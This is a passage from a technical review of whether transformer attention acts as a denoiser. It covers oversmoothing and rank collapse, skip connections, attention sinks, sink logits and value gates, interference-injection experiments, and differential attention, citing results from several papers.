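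A model can be trained to satisfy conditions of this kind. Sarıtaş and Yıldız point to Primal-Attention, a 2023 method based on the singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA that allows separate queries and keys. Its developers added a term to the training loss that pushes the model towards the decomposition, and didn't claim that ordinary training produces it without that term.

The toy model of Maulen-Soto and Boyer learns a principal axis without such a term, but in its score matrix instead of its values. It learns one axis for the whole data distribution, whereas Teo and Nguyen's heads would have to find new axes for every input. Maulen-Soto and Boyer prove that the result also holds approximately for long finite prompts. The model learns further axes one at a time if training is restricted to directions orthogonal to those already found.

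The keys of trained language models do have a few dominant principal axes. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes Loki, a method that runs ordinary PCA on keys collected from sample text and keeps a quarter or an eighth of the axes. Loki uses the shortened keys to estimate the attention scores with less computation and select the most relevant tokens. The PCA is done outside the model, before the model is used, and does not use the value vectors.

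## Whether trained attention layers smooth or sharpen differences between tokens

If attention performed kernel PCA, it would keep what distinguishes tokens and drop what they share. In the other versions of the denoising claim, attention removes deviations, so tokens should grow more alike from layer to layer. Researchers call this smoothing, or oversmoothing when it destroys useful differences. Early theorems suggested that smoothing was unavoidable, but they apply to attention without skip connections. In a full model, the value-output matrix can reverse the effect, so whether trained layers smooth or sharpen differences has to be measured.

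### Why repeated averaging removes differences

Take one entry of the token vectors and list its values across n tokens. Attention replaces each value with a weighted average of the list, so no new value can fall outside the old range. If every token gives every other token a weight of at least ε, the range must also shrink. That minimum weight contributes the same amount to every average, namely ε times the sum of the list. Only the remaining weight, 1 − nε per token, can make the averages differ, so

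new range ≤ (1 − nε) · old range

With two tokens and weights of at least 0.25, each step at least halves the difference.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, describe this smoothing as low-pass filtering. They split a list of values into its mean and the remainder, which they call the high-frequency part. They prove that repeatedly applying the same softmax matrix makes the high-frequency part vanishingly small relative to the mean, however the model computes the scores, unless the list settles at exactly zero. The product of several different softmax matrices has the same property. But if the matrices keep changing from layer to layer, the tokens are only certain to converge if the attention weights stay above some minimum, so heads that get sharper with depth can preserve differences.

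The theorem also requires every weight to be positive, but a causal mask sets some weights to zero. Tokens still converge, but to the first token, which attends only to itself and never changes. Repeated averaging would then give every token the first one's deviation instead of cancelling deviations across many tokens.

The paper's bound for a single layer is much weaker than its limit theorem:

differences after ≤ √(n e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1)) · ‖V‖ · differences before

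Here α is the largest absolute score and ‖V‖ is the most the value matrix can stretch a vector. The square root is never below 1, and for 197 tokens and α = 1 it is about 2.7. The bound therefore guarantees shrinkage only if the value matrix shrinks vectors, which would shrink the mean as well. It doesn't show that a dozen layers make tokens noticeably more alike.

### Rank collapse

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a faster convergence for networks of attention layers with no skip connections or MLPs. Let r be the size of what remains after subtracting the best-fitting common vector from all tokens. For L layers with H heads each,

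r after L layers ≤ c^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) · r^(3ᴸ), with c = 4βH/√d

where β is an upper limit on the product of the sizes of a head's score matrix and value-output matrix.

The power of three comes from the softmax. Each token can be written as the common vector plus a deviation. After the softmax cancels the other terms, the scores have one part that is the same for every reading token and another that contains products of two deviations. With only the first part, all tokens would use the same weights and receive the same average. Differences between the averages therefore come from the second part, which the averaging multiplies by a third deviation, so small deviations are roughly cubed at each layer. With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 10⁻⁸ after three.

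The bound guarantees collapse only if c·r² is below 1, which requires small weights or tokens that are already similar. In experiments, collapse was more common than this condition suggests. Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections and MLPs from three standard models, and the tokens converged rapidly both before and after training. The low-pass paper argues that the proof may be missing an assumption, but it agrees that collapse occurs.

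Collapse denoises tokens only if their clean vectors are all identical. Otherwise, it would erase the signal along with the noise, as would the clustering in models with identity weights.

Dong and colleagues also showed that skip connections can keep the differences between tokens from vanishing. A network with skip connections is a sum over paths, and at each layer a path either goes through one head or bypasses attention. The path that bypasses every layer preserves the original differences, and for infinitely many choices of weights the differences do not shrink at any depth. The low-pass paper still described gradual smoothing as inevitable, on the grounds that skip connections and MLPs amplify the mean and the differences equally, but a case with two tokens shows why that is wrong.

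### Two tokens with a skip connection

Suppose each token is a single number, 3 for the first and 1 for the second. Their common part is 2, and they differ by 2. Each token gives itself a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25, so the attention matrix is

A = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.75]]

The averages are 2.5 and 1.5. The common part is still 2, and the difference has halved. The value-output matrix is now just a number h, which multiplies these averages before the skip connection adds them to the old values. One layer therefore multiplies the common part by 1 + h and the difference by 1 + 0.5h:

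| h | Common part × | Difference × | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 and 2.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 and 0.25 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |

With h = 1, the difference grows but the common part grows faster, so the tokens become relatively more alike. This is dilution, as in the three-token example, and ten such layers would leave 6% of the original relative difference. With h = −1, the common part vanishes, leaving only the difference. Any h between −4/3 and 0 makes the tokens relatively less alike, even though the attention weights stay the same.

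Tokens can therefore become more similar without being denoised. If their common part is an error, such as the offset of 0.3 that all tokens shared in the earlier example, h = −1 removes the error and h = 1 amplifies it.

### Eigenvalues of the value-output matrix

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, extend this calculation to any number of tokens and dimensions. They assume that one layer repeats with fixed attention weights and no normalisation or MLP. The layer then multiplies each pattern in the token vectors by

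1 + λμ

where λ is an eigenvalue of the value-output matrix and μ is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix. Patterns that all tokens share have μ = 1, and all other patterns have a smaller μ. (In the two-token case, μ is 1 for the common part and 0.5 for the difference.) After many layers, the pattern with the largest factor dominates. If every λ is positive, this is a shared pattern, and all tokens end up pointing the same way. If every λ lies between −1 and 0, a pattern of differences dominates and the tokens stay distinct. Without the skip connection the factor is λμ, so smoothing always wins.

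In both cases only one pattern usually remains, so the rank falls to one even when the tokens do not become alike. A low rank is therefore weak evidence of smoothing.

Dovonon and colleagues then measured how much each type of layer changes the tokens' average cosine similarity and effective rank. Most of the models were vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The exceptions were ViT-Ti, trained on CIFAR-100, and Crammed BERT, a language model trained on a single GPU in a day.

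| Model | Similarity, attention | Similarity, MLP | Rank, attention | Rank, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.2 | +5.2 |
| ViT-S | +0.13 | +0.26 | −15.5 | −13.4 |
| ViT-B | +0.16 | +0.01 | −10.2 | −10.3 |
| DeiT-B | +0.19 | −0.05 | −14.3 | −8.8 |
| ViT-L | +0.07 | −0.06 | −18.7 | −17.3 |
| DeiT3-L | +0.21 | +0.12 | −16.9 | −21.1 |
| Crammed BERT | +0.26 | +0.11 | −5.9 | −6.5 |

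Attention made tokens more similar and lowered their effective rank in all seven models, as expected if attention denoises. The MLPs had no consistent effect on similarity, but in most models they lowered the rank about as much as attention did. Normalisation raised the rank again. With these effects combined, tokens grew more similar with depth in the large ImageNet models and less similar in ViT-Ti, while their similarity fluctuated in Crammed BERT.

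The eigenvalues of the value-output matrix are not enough to predict what attention does in a full language model. Dovonon and colleagues trained versions of some models in which these eigenvalues had to be all negative or all positive. In ViT-Ti, attention changed similarity by −0.09 in the negative version and +0.05 in the positive one, as the eigenvalue theory predicts. In Crammed BERT, attention raised similarity by 0.26 in the negative version and only 0.04 in the positive one, the reverse of the prediction. Dovonon and colleagues suspect that the cause is the learned factors in the normalisation step, which can be negative and flip the sign of the update.

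### Why low rank is misleading in language models

Effective rank drops sharply in current language models. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* found that it falls to a minimum in the middle layers and then rises again in 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families. The profile is flat at the start of training, and the dip develops later. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports that a standard model's middle layers concentrate almost everything in a few directions. *ShiftRAG* (2026) found that the covariance between tokens generally rose with depth, while effective rank fell or stayed low, in versions of Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

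Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the drop in effective rank in the middle layers to the first token rather than to smoothing. The first token's vector becomes enormous at those layers. Effective rank depends on how squared length is distributed over directions. If one vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,000 others, it accounts for 99.9% of the total squared length. The effective rank is then close to 1, even if the other vectors point in every direction.

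To test this explanation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the first-layer MLP's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. Their entropy measure, the logarithm of an effective rank, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the large vector in several stages, and the drop disappeared completely only when the researchers removed all of them. In these models, then, most of the drop comes from an MLP adding one huge vector rather than from attention averaging.

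This also weakens the evidence in *How Language Models Compress and Compare* against the projection version of the claim. In that study, attention raised effective rank at the bottleneck layer and the MLP lowered it, but both changes could reflect the size of a single vector and be weak evidence about the other tokens. The study subtracted the mean of the tokens first, which doesn't solve the problem because the huge vector remains far from the mean.

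Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it is a better measure here. *OrthoRank* (2025) tracked it through the layers of five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Tokens became more similar to the first token with depth, but their similarity to an ordinary token at position 50 showed no consistent trend. If attention steadily removed the differences between tokens, both similarities should have risen. In GPT-2 Medium, *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found a group of tokens whose cosine similarity to one another was 1, while the rest stayed distinct. Tokens may therefore become alike within groups even if they don't all converge.

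### Separating attention from the other layers

Attention smooths strongly in untrained models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared the last tokens of different texts in randomly initialized networks. A single attention layer raised their similarity from 0.31 to 0.98, whereas a version with only MLPs reached 0.49. Untrained attention weights are nearly uniform, so each last token receives an average over its whole text, and these averages are very similar. The averaging removes differences between the tokens, including those that distinguish one text from another.

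Skip connections don't always prevent collapse during training either. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) placed seven attention layers in a row in models with about 370 million parameters. At the higher of two learning rates, the early layers had a stable rank close to 1 after 1,000 steps, and training later diverged. Stable rank is the total squared size of the token vectors divided by their squared size along the strongest direction. The same number of Mamba-2 layers, which mix tokens without softmax attention, kept higher ranks. But a few huge vectors can also lower stable rank, and the attention-only language models described earlier trained successfully with 24 or more layers.

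The most direct measurement in trained language models comes from Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. They examined a single attention step in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, one head at a time. They compared the average cosine similarity of the tokens before the step with three versions of the result:

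- When each token attended only to itself, so that only the value-output matrix acted, similarity fell.
- With the head's real attention weights, it rose again and ended slightly above its starting value.
- With uniform attention weights, it rose much further.

The value-output matrix and the averaging therefore pull in opposite directions, and averaging wins by a small margin.

Súkeník and colleagues also derive when more even attention makes tokens more alike. They treat each token as a shared mean plus a deviation. More even attention increases smoothing if the value-output matrix preserves the direction of the deviations on average (positive h in the two-token case). It decreases smoothing if the matrix reverses them without overshooting (h between −1 and 0). About half of the heads meet the first condition and few meet the second. The theorem does not determine the effect for the remaining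 heads.

These results support a weak form of the claim. The average head makes tokens slightly more alike, and would make them much more alike if it attended evenly. Most heads limit this smoothing by concentrating on a few tokens, often an attention sink. The measurement covers individual heads, with their outputs scaled up to match the size of the token vectors, so it doesn't give the net effect of a whole layer. It also can't show whether the differences that a head removes are noise.

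### Subtracting a token's own value

A standard head can't reduce the differences between tokens while leaving their common part alone. In the two-token case, a single number h controls both. Replacing the attention matrix A with A − I, where I is the identity matrix, separates the two by subtracting each token's own value from the average:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ OV xⱼ − OV xᵢ = OV (Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ)

The part that all tokens share cancels out of the layer's update. With two tokens, the layer therefore leaves the shared part unchanged and multiplies the difference between them by 1 − 0.5h. The difference halves when h = 1, disappears when h = 2, and grows when h is negative.

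If OV is h times the identity, adding this output to the old vector gives

(1 − h) · xᵢ + h · (weighted average)

This is the shrinking skip connection that the collective denoising algorithms require and standard transformers lack.

*Transformers as Unrolled Inference in Probabilistic Laplacian Eigenmaps* (Ravuri and Lawrence, 2025) derives A − I, the attention matrix minus the identity, from a method for representing data in few dimensions while keeping neighbouring points close together. The method's objective penalizes squared distances between neighbours, so a gradient descent step moves each token towards the average of its neighbours. Ravuri and Lawrence tested replacing A with A − I in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, and a GPT-2 model with about 125 million parameters. The first two had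 better validation results with the change, and the GPT-2 model's training loss fell slightly faster. The evidence is weak, because the vision model reached only about 26% accuracy, against 40% for a published benchmark, and the GPT-2 comparison used only one run with the change and one without.

Venkatasubramanian, Moushegian and colleagues (2026) explain the link to denoising. Suppose X contains noisy vectors and we want clean vectors Y that stay close to X but differ little between neighbours. Minimizing the squared distance from X plus ρ times the weighted squared differences between neighbours gives, for small ρ and symmetric weights that sum to one for each token,

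Y ≈ X + ρ(A − I)X

Singhal and colleagues proposed the consensus mechanism in 2025 as a replacement for attention. It always smooths differences between tokens, with neighbours chosen by position in the sequence. In tests on text, DNA and proteins, it trained stably over a wider range of learning rates than attention did. They also propose combining it with ordinary attention to preserve performance, which suggests that smoothing can't replace everything attention does.

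*Exclusive Self Attention* (Zhai, 2026) removes a token's own value differently, by deleting the part of a head's output that lies along the token's value vector. In a trained language model with 1.3 billion parameters, Zhai found that an unmodified head's output tends to point in the same direction as that vector, increasingly so in deeper layers. With the change, average accuracy on eight tests rose from 53.2% to 53.5% in a 0.7-billion-parameter model and from 58.1% to 59.4% in a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Zhai's explanation is that the skip connection already carries the token's own information, so the head can concentrate on the context. But the change can also help with denoising. In the three-token example, it would turn (1, 0.4) into about (1.12, 0.09), because the rest of the head's output points against the token's deviation. The accuracy gains don't distinguish between these explanations.

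*Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026) reports the largest tests of A − I. It uses I − A, which is equivalent because the learned matrices can reverse the sign. Converting three of the 12 heads in each layer of a vision transformer to this form raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.5% to 82.7%. In language models, converting every head worked best, and the gain grew with model size. Bits per byte fell from 0.8775 to 0.8741 with 135 million parameters and from 0.6850 to 0.6790 with 1.45 billion, averaged over several training runs.

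The modified heads can smooth or sharpen, depending on the sign of the value-output matrix, and training mostly led to smoothing. In the image classifiers, tokens became more alike with depth than in the standard model. In the language models, the tokens of a text spread over fewer directions. This is good evidence that some smoothing is useful and that standard attention does too little of it. However, the scores may also have improved because a modified head outputs nothing when a token attends only to itself, which gives the model an easy way to switch the head off.

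Less smoothing has also improved models. The low-pass paper gave each head a learned factor that can amplify the uneven part of its attention matrix, which raised the accuracy of vision transformers by up to 1.1%. The amount of smoothing seems to matter less than which differences it removes. For image classification, Zhang and Papyan measure the signal-to-noise ratio as the length of the tokens' mean divided by their spread around it, and their modified heads increase this ratio. The measure makes sense when all patches of a photograph share one label, but each token in a text has to predict a different next word, so the mean of the text approximates the clean vector poorly. Zhang and Papyan therefore also grouped tokens by the word that follows them. The modified heads reduced the share of the total variance that came from differences within these groups rather than between them.

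## Noise that a weighted average passes on, and gates that block it

Averaging reduces a deviation only if a head spreads its weight over several tokens and those tokens do not share the deviation. Wang objects that standard attention cannot compensate when these conditions fail. A head can weight some tokens more than others, but it passes on everything in their value vectors. And because the weights sum to one, it must put weight on some tokens even when none are relevant. Wang added a mechanism to small language models to address each problem, and both improved the models slightly. It is less clear that the improvement comes from removing noise.

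### Superposition and interference

A vector with d entries has only d independent directions, but a model may have far more than d features to represent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that a network can fit them in by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a layer that reads one feature also picks up part of any other active feature that overlaps with it.

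Suppose three features share a plane, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a layer reads the first by taking the dot product with (1, 0). If only the second feature is active, with strength 1, the reading is −0.5 when it should be 0. No linear map can fix this, because a map that sends the second and third directions to zero sends the whole plane to zero. A threshold that replaces negative readings with zero removes the false −0.5. Wang cites theoretical work that found that, in general, linear readings can't push interference below a certain level but thresholds can. A head's value-output matrix is linear. The MLPs contain thresholds, but they act only after the heads have added their outputs to the residual stream.

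Averaging still cancels interference that differs from token to token. But it passes on the interference in a single heavily weighted token, and any unwanted feature that every token carries, such as one that marks the text as French.

Attention can also filter out whole tokens. Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, defines noise as entire vectors that are irrelevant to the task. The best average gives equal weight to the relevant vectors and none to the rest. Brothers proves that attention approaches this average if the relevant vectors have similar scores that are well above all the others. The gap has to be large when relevant tokens are rare. With 10 relevant tokens among 1,000, and equal scores within each group, a gap of 5 leaves 40% of the weight on irrelevant tokens, while a gap of 10 leaves 0.4%.

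### Attention sinks as a way to read almost nothing

When no token is relevant to a head, the head usually puts its weight on an attention sink with a short value vector, so its output is close to zero. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in the first layer of the language model Gemma 7B. One head responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest.

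The first token's vector in the residual stream is very long, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that its keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. It still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also describes such attention sinks in BERT, which attends in both directions, and in vision transformers, where they tend to fall on uninformative patches of background.

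Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* why the sink's value shrinks during training. The gradient that reaches a value vector is proportional to the attention the token receives. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one token but should output almost nothing, nearly all the gradient that shrinks the output goes to that token's value. As the value gets shorter, attention to the token adds less to the output, which reinforces the head's tendency to put weight there.

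A head could also bring its output close to zero by averaging over many tokens. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differential Transformer V2* that an equal average of 8,192 uncorrelated value vectors of the same length is only about 1% as long as each of them. But this works only if the vectors are uncorrelated, so a sink is more reliable.

Sinks become more common as models grow. Barbero and colleagues found that the share of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their weight on average was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. They argue that large models need sinks to keep tokens from mixing too much. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors changed much more if they had removed the start marker. This supports their argument, but removing the marker can also simply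 break a model. In small models that always saw the marker during training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

### A sink logit and two value gates

Wang's first addition, the *sink logit*, lets a head read nothing without a sink token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models already use it. Each head learns a number b, which adds a term to the denominator of the softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

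Here sᵢⱼ is token i's score for token j. The effect is the same as adding an extra key whose value is always zero. When all the real scores are low, most of the weight goes to this extra key and the head's output is close to zero.

To filter the values, Wang multiplies each value vector vⱼ by a gate gⱼ between 0 and 1 before the head averages them. The *norm gate* depends only on the vector's length:

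gⱼ = sigmoid(8 (‖vⱼ‖/√d − τ))

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ is a learned threshold, so the gate suppresses short vectors. The *projection gate*, which comes from Bu and colleagues, depends on direction:

gⱼ = sigmoid(w·vⱼ + c)

The vector w and the number c are learned. Both gates start almost fully open, so they close only if training finds this useful.

Each gate multiplies a whole value vector by one number. It can suppress a vector that is mostly interference, but if a vector contains both signal and interference, the gate shrinks both by the same factor and so can't separate them.

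### How much each mechanism helps

Wang trained matched models of four sizes on web text, with three random starts for each variant. The table shows how much the sink logit lowers the loss compared with standard attention, and how much each gate lowers it further. Reducing the loss by 0.01 lowers perplexity by about 1%.

| Parameters | Sink logit | Norm gate added | Projection gate added |
|---|---|---|---|
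| 10M | 0.0185 | −0.0008 | 0.0036 |
| 50M | 0.0068 | 0.0030 | 0.0065 |
| 124M | 0.0052 | 0.0036 | 0.0054 |
| 350M | 0.0103 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 |

In the smallest models, almost all the benefit comes from the sink logit, which makes it possible to read nothing, while at 350M a gate adds about as much as the sink logit. Wang concludes that filtering matters more as models grow. The trend is steady for the norm gate but less so for the projection gate. The sink logit's benefit at 350M is also very uncertain, because the three runs improved by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026. In the two runs where the sink logit helped least, the projection gate added more than 0.011.

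The two benefits overlap considerably, although Wang calls them largely additive. At 124M, the sink logit lowers the loss by 0.0052 on its own but by only 0.0015 when the model already has a projection gate. All these gains are small, and on two accuracy tests at 124M, the differences between variants were within the variation between runs.

In the trained models, the mechanisms replace the first token's role as an attention sink. At 124M parameters, standard attention placed 6.0% of its weight on the first token, whose value vector was 0.42 times the usual length. With a sink logit, the first token's share fell to 0.5% and its value vector had a normal length, while the empty key received 31% of the weight. At 350M, the empty key received 53%. The much larger gpt-oss-20b also places substantial weight on the empty key, 48% in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and 34% in the others.

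Wang's projection gate didn't remove the sink. The first token still received 7.1% of the weight, but the gate suppressed its value, so the value vector no longer had to be short. Bu and colleagues, by contrast, report that their gate greatly reduces sinks, although both studies found that values stop shrinking. Wang's result is easier to explain, because a gate computed from a token's value is the same for every token that attends to it, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its weight somewhere.

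A gate that depends on the reading token doesn't have this limitation. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a sigmoid gate computed from the reading token's vector. The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

### Injecting interference

To test whether the gates filter noise, Wang added interference to trained models without retraining them. In each head and text, Wang selected the quarter of the value vectors with the smallest lengths, reasoning that a filter should reject these, and added another vector to each. The added vector's length was the head's median value length multiplied by a factor called the dose. Its direction came from a value vector of the same head at another position, usually in a different text, so the interference looked like real content but was unrelated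 to the context. The table shows how much the loss rose in the 124M models.

| Model | Attention on corrupted values | Dose 0.4 | Dose 0.8 | Dose 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36% | 0.110 | 2.63 | 4.95 |
| Sink logit | 20% | 0.021 | 0.13 | 3.16 |
| Norm gate | 44% | 0.042 | 4.40 | 6.82 |
| Projection gate | 22% | 0.029 | 0.26 | 1.89 |
| Sink logit and norm gate | 30% | 0.020 | 0.51 | 5.54 |
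| Sink logit and projection gate | 19% | 0.020 | 0.18 | 1.77 |

At dose 0.4, the models with both mechanisms lost 0.020, compared with 0.110 for the standard model. But the model with only the sink logit, which filters nothing, lost 0.021. Wang attributes this to lower exposure, which is consistent with the measurements. The model with a sink logit placed 20% of its attention on corrupted values, compared with 36% in the standard model, which is roughly like lowering the dose from 0.4 to 0.22. The standard model lost a similar amount, 0.018, at dose 0.2.

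The norm gate provides better evidence of filtering. The model with this gate placed more attention on the corrupted values than the standard model, yet its loss rose by less than half as much at dose 0.4. At higher doses it did worse than standard attention, because noise makes a vector longer, which opens the gate. If a value has half the median length and the noise is at right angles to it, a dose of 0.4 raises its length to 0.64 of the median, and a dose of 0.8 raises it to 0.94.

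The projection gate held up better at high doses, but it is vulnerable to noise along w, the direction that controls the gate. When Wang corrupted the shorter half of the values at dose 0.4, the model with this gate lost 0.56 if the noise pointed along w and 0.05 if it pointed in a random fixed direction.

The test may exaggerate how much unfiltered interference harms standard attention, because part of the standard model's loss may come from disrupting attention sinks. Sinks work only because their value vectors are short, so the shortest value vectors probably include theirs. Adding noise to these vectors makes a head output something when it should output almost nothing.

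### Why the type of noise matters

The denoising theories usually assume independent Gaussian noise, which turned out to be the least harmful kind. With the shorter half of the values corrupted at dose 0.4, the standard 124M model lost 0.032 with Gaussian noise and 0.48 with structured interference taken from other texts, although the two kinds of noise had the same length.

Another of Wang's conditions shows how much of this difference comes from cancellation. All corrupted values in a head received the same random vector, so averaging could not cancel the noise. The loss rose by 0.102, about three times as much as with independent Gaussian noise. Because the loss grew roughly with the square of the Gaussian dose, an increase three times as large suggests that about 1.8 times as much noise reached the output. Averaging over three equally weighted tokens would reduce independent noise by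 about the same factor. So cancellation seems to help these heads only modestly, probably because they put most of their weight on a few tokens.

The remaining gap between 0.102 and 0.48 must have another cause. Interference made from real value vectors probably lies in directions that later layers use, whereas a random vector lies mostly in directions that matter less.

The difference was much smaller in the pretrained Pythia models, which have 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. With the shortest quarter of the values corrupted, structured interference was only 1.5 to 3 times as harmful as Gaussian noise at doses up to 0.8.

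### Whether the gates really filter noise

On ordinary text, token identity explains about 80% of the variation in gate values. The gates suppress line breaks, full stops, commas and words such as "the" and "and" most strongly, and "which", "not" and "can" least. A fixed scaling factor for each token could produce most of this pattern, whereas interference should vary with the context. Wang replies that the gates also respond to injected interference, which changes a value vector but not the token.

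The gates' benefit also depends on making a head's output smaller. A gated head computes an ordinary average with adjusted weights, then multiplies it by the share of the original weight that passed the gates:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼgⱼvⱼ = Zᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢⱼgⱼ/Zᵢ) vⱼ, with Zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼgⱼ

When Wang trained models with the adjusted weights but without the factor Zᵢ, the gate stayed almost fully open and didn't help. Moving weight between tokens is evidently not enough, and some of what Wang counts as filtering may be another way for a head to read less. But the trained gates gave quite different values to tokens that the same head was reading, which they wouldn't do if they served only to turn down the whole output.

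Wang showed filtering more directly with a toy task, training a single head to report which of 16 relevant features appeared among 64 items, each containing one feature. The 64-dimensional value space had to hold up to 512 features. When the keys contained no information about the items' content, the norm gate came close to the error of a model that received zeros in place of the irrelevant items, while letting the head read nothing didn't help. When the keys did contain that information, standard attention ignored the irrelevant items and the gate had no advantage. A value gate is therefore useful when the scores don't distinguish the tokens to avoid, which matches the condition in Brothers's theorem.

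The loss measurements cover models with up to 350M parameters and use one text collection and fairly little training data. The injection tests use one run per model. Wang's checks on larger pretrained models cover the sinks and the damage from interference, but not the benefit of adding a filter.

### Attention noise as misplaced weight

Other researchers use "attention noise" to mean weight on tokens that are irrelevant or carry little information. *Differential Transformer* (2024) tries to cancel such weight by computing two tables of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, in each head and subtracting one from the other:

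output = (A₁ − λA₂) V

Here V contains the value vectors and λ is learned. If A₁ gives three tokens the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A₂ gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and λ = 0.5, then A₁ − λA₂ gives them 0.5, 0 and 0. The subtraction improves token selection by cancelling weight that both tables place on irrelevant tokens. It doesn't filter the tokens' content, so interference inside the first token's value vector still passes through.

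In *Differential Transformer*'s tests on models with 3 billion parameters, replacing standard attention with the paper's design raised the weight on an answer at the end of a long context from 0.09 to 0.40 and lowered the weight on irrelevant text from 0.49 to 0.01. Accuracy at finding two of six facts hidden in a 4,000-token context rose from 55% to 85%. The paper estimates that the design needs about 65% of the parameters or training text to match a standard model's loss.

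The noise-cancelling explanation is only partly right. In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) trained a model of this type and found that the two tables agree most on unimportant tokens, as the explanation predicts. But in most layers, fewer of the final weights were close to zero than in a standard model, and many were clearly negative. Kong and colleagues attribute the model's better performance to these negative weights, less duplication between heads and smoother training.

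In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) worry that the subtraction removes too much, since models rely on attention sinks. In their differential models, 41% of the weights on the start marker were negative. Their alternative averages several sets of scores before the softmax, which reduces attention to special tokens and punctuation less than the subtraction does. At 1.2 billion parameters, average accuracy on eight tests was 47.2% for standard attention, 47.6% for the differential version and 48.9% for theirs. They conclude that a model should not remove attention noise completely.

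These results don't show that complete removal is harmful, because the differential model still beat the standard one and the small gaps may be due to chance. When Kobyzev and colleagues used their method in the top 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the layers of a 125M model, accuracy showed no clear trend (39.6%, 40.6%, 39.7% and 40.4%). Using it only in the bottom half gave 39.0%, below the standard model's 39.8%. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample, because its models remain competitive even though its method sets more than 99% of the weights to exactly zero and eliminates sinks.

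It is also doubtful that the Integral Transformer removes noise from the scores. It splits a head's D-dimensional queries and keys into S shorter pieces, computes a score from each piece and averages the results. But the dot products of the pieces add up to the dot product of the full vectors, so the average is

(1/S) Σₛ qₛ·kₛ / √(D/S) = q·k / (√S · √D)

This is the ordinary attention score divided by an extra √S. Unless position encoding treats the pieces differently, the layer can compute the same functions as standard attention and differs only in starting training with more even attention weights.

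### What the gains imply about plain attention

If averaging already removed all harmful noise, an added filter should help little, so the gains are evidence against the strongest version of the denoising claim. They are weaker evidence that plain attention cannot filter, because an added mechanism may only make an existing solution easier to learn. Ye and colleagues note that two ordinary heads could perform the differential subtraction if their output matrices were exact opposites, but they expect such a pair to be hard to learn. In January 2026 they reported that, after a trillion training tokens, the second version of their design had a loss 0.02 to 0.03 lower than a standard model's. The training runs were not yet finished.

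A gate can also help without blocking anything. Qiu and colleagues compared several designs in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. Multiplying each head's output by a gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, and gating the values lowered it to 5.82. Adding query heads with as many extra parameters as the output gate lowered it only to 5.95. Perplexity also fell to 5.82 when they added a nonlinear function of the reading token to the head's output instead of multiplying by a gate. This version can't scale down a noisy output, so much of the gain probably comes from the extra nonlinearity.

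## Attention heads that subtract directions in language models

A value gate keeps interference out of the residual stream but can't remove what is already there. With a plain skip connection, removal requires a later component to write the negative of what an earlier one wrote. Some attention heads do this. In the two best-studied cases, heads remove a positional signal that earlier layers have probably finished using, and an overconfident prediction of the next word. Neither seems to be removed because it fails to fit what the tokens share.

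### How to recognize a subtraction

Suppose an early head adds the vector b to a token's residual stream, and a later head adds h. The projection ratio

r = h·b / ‖b‖²

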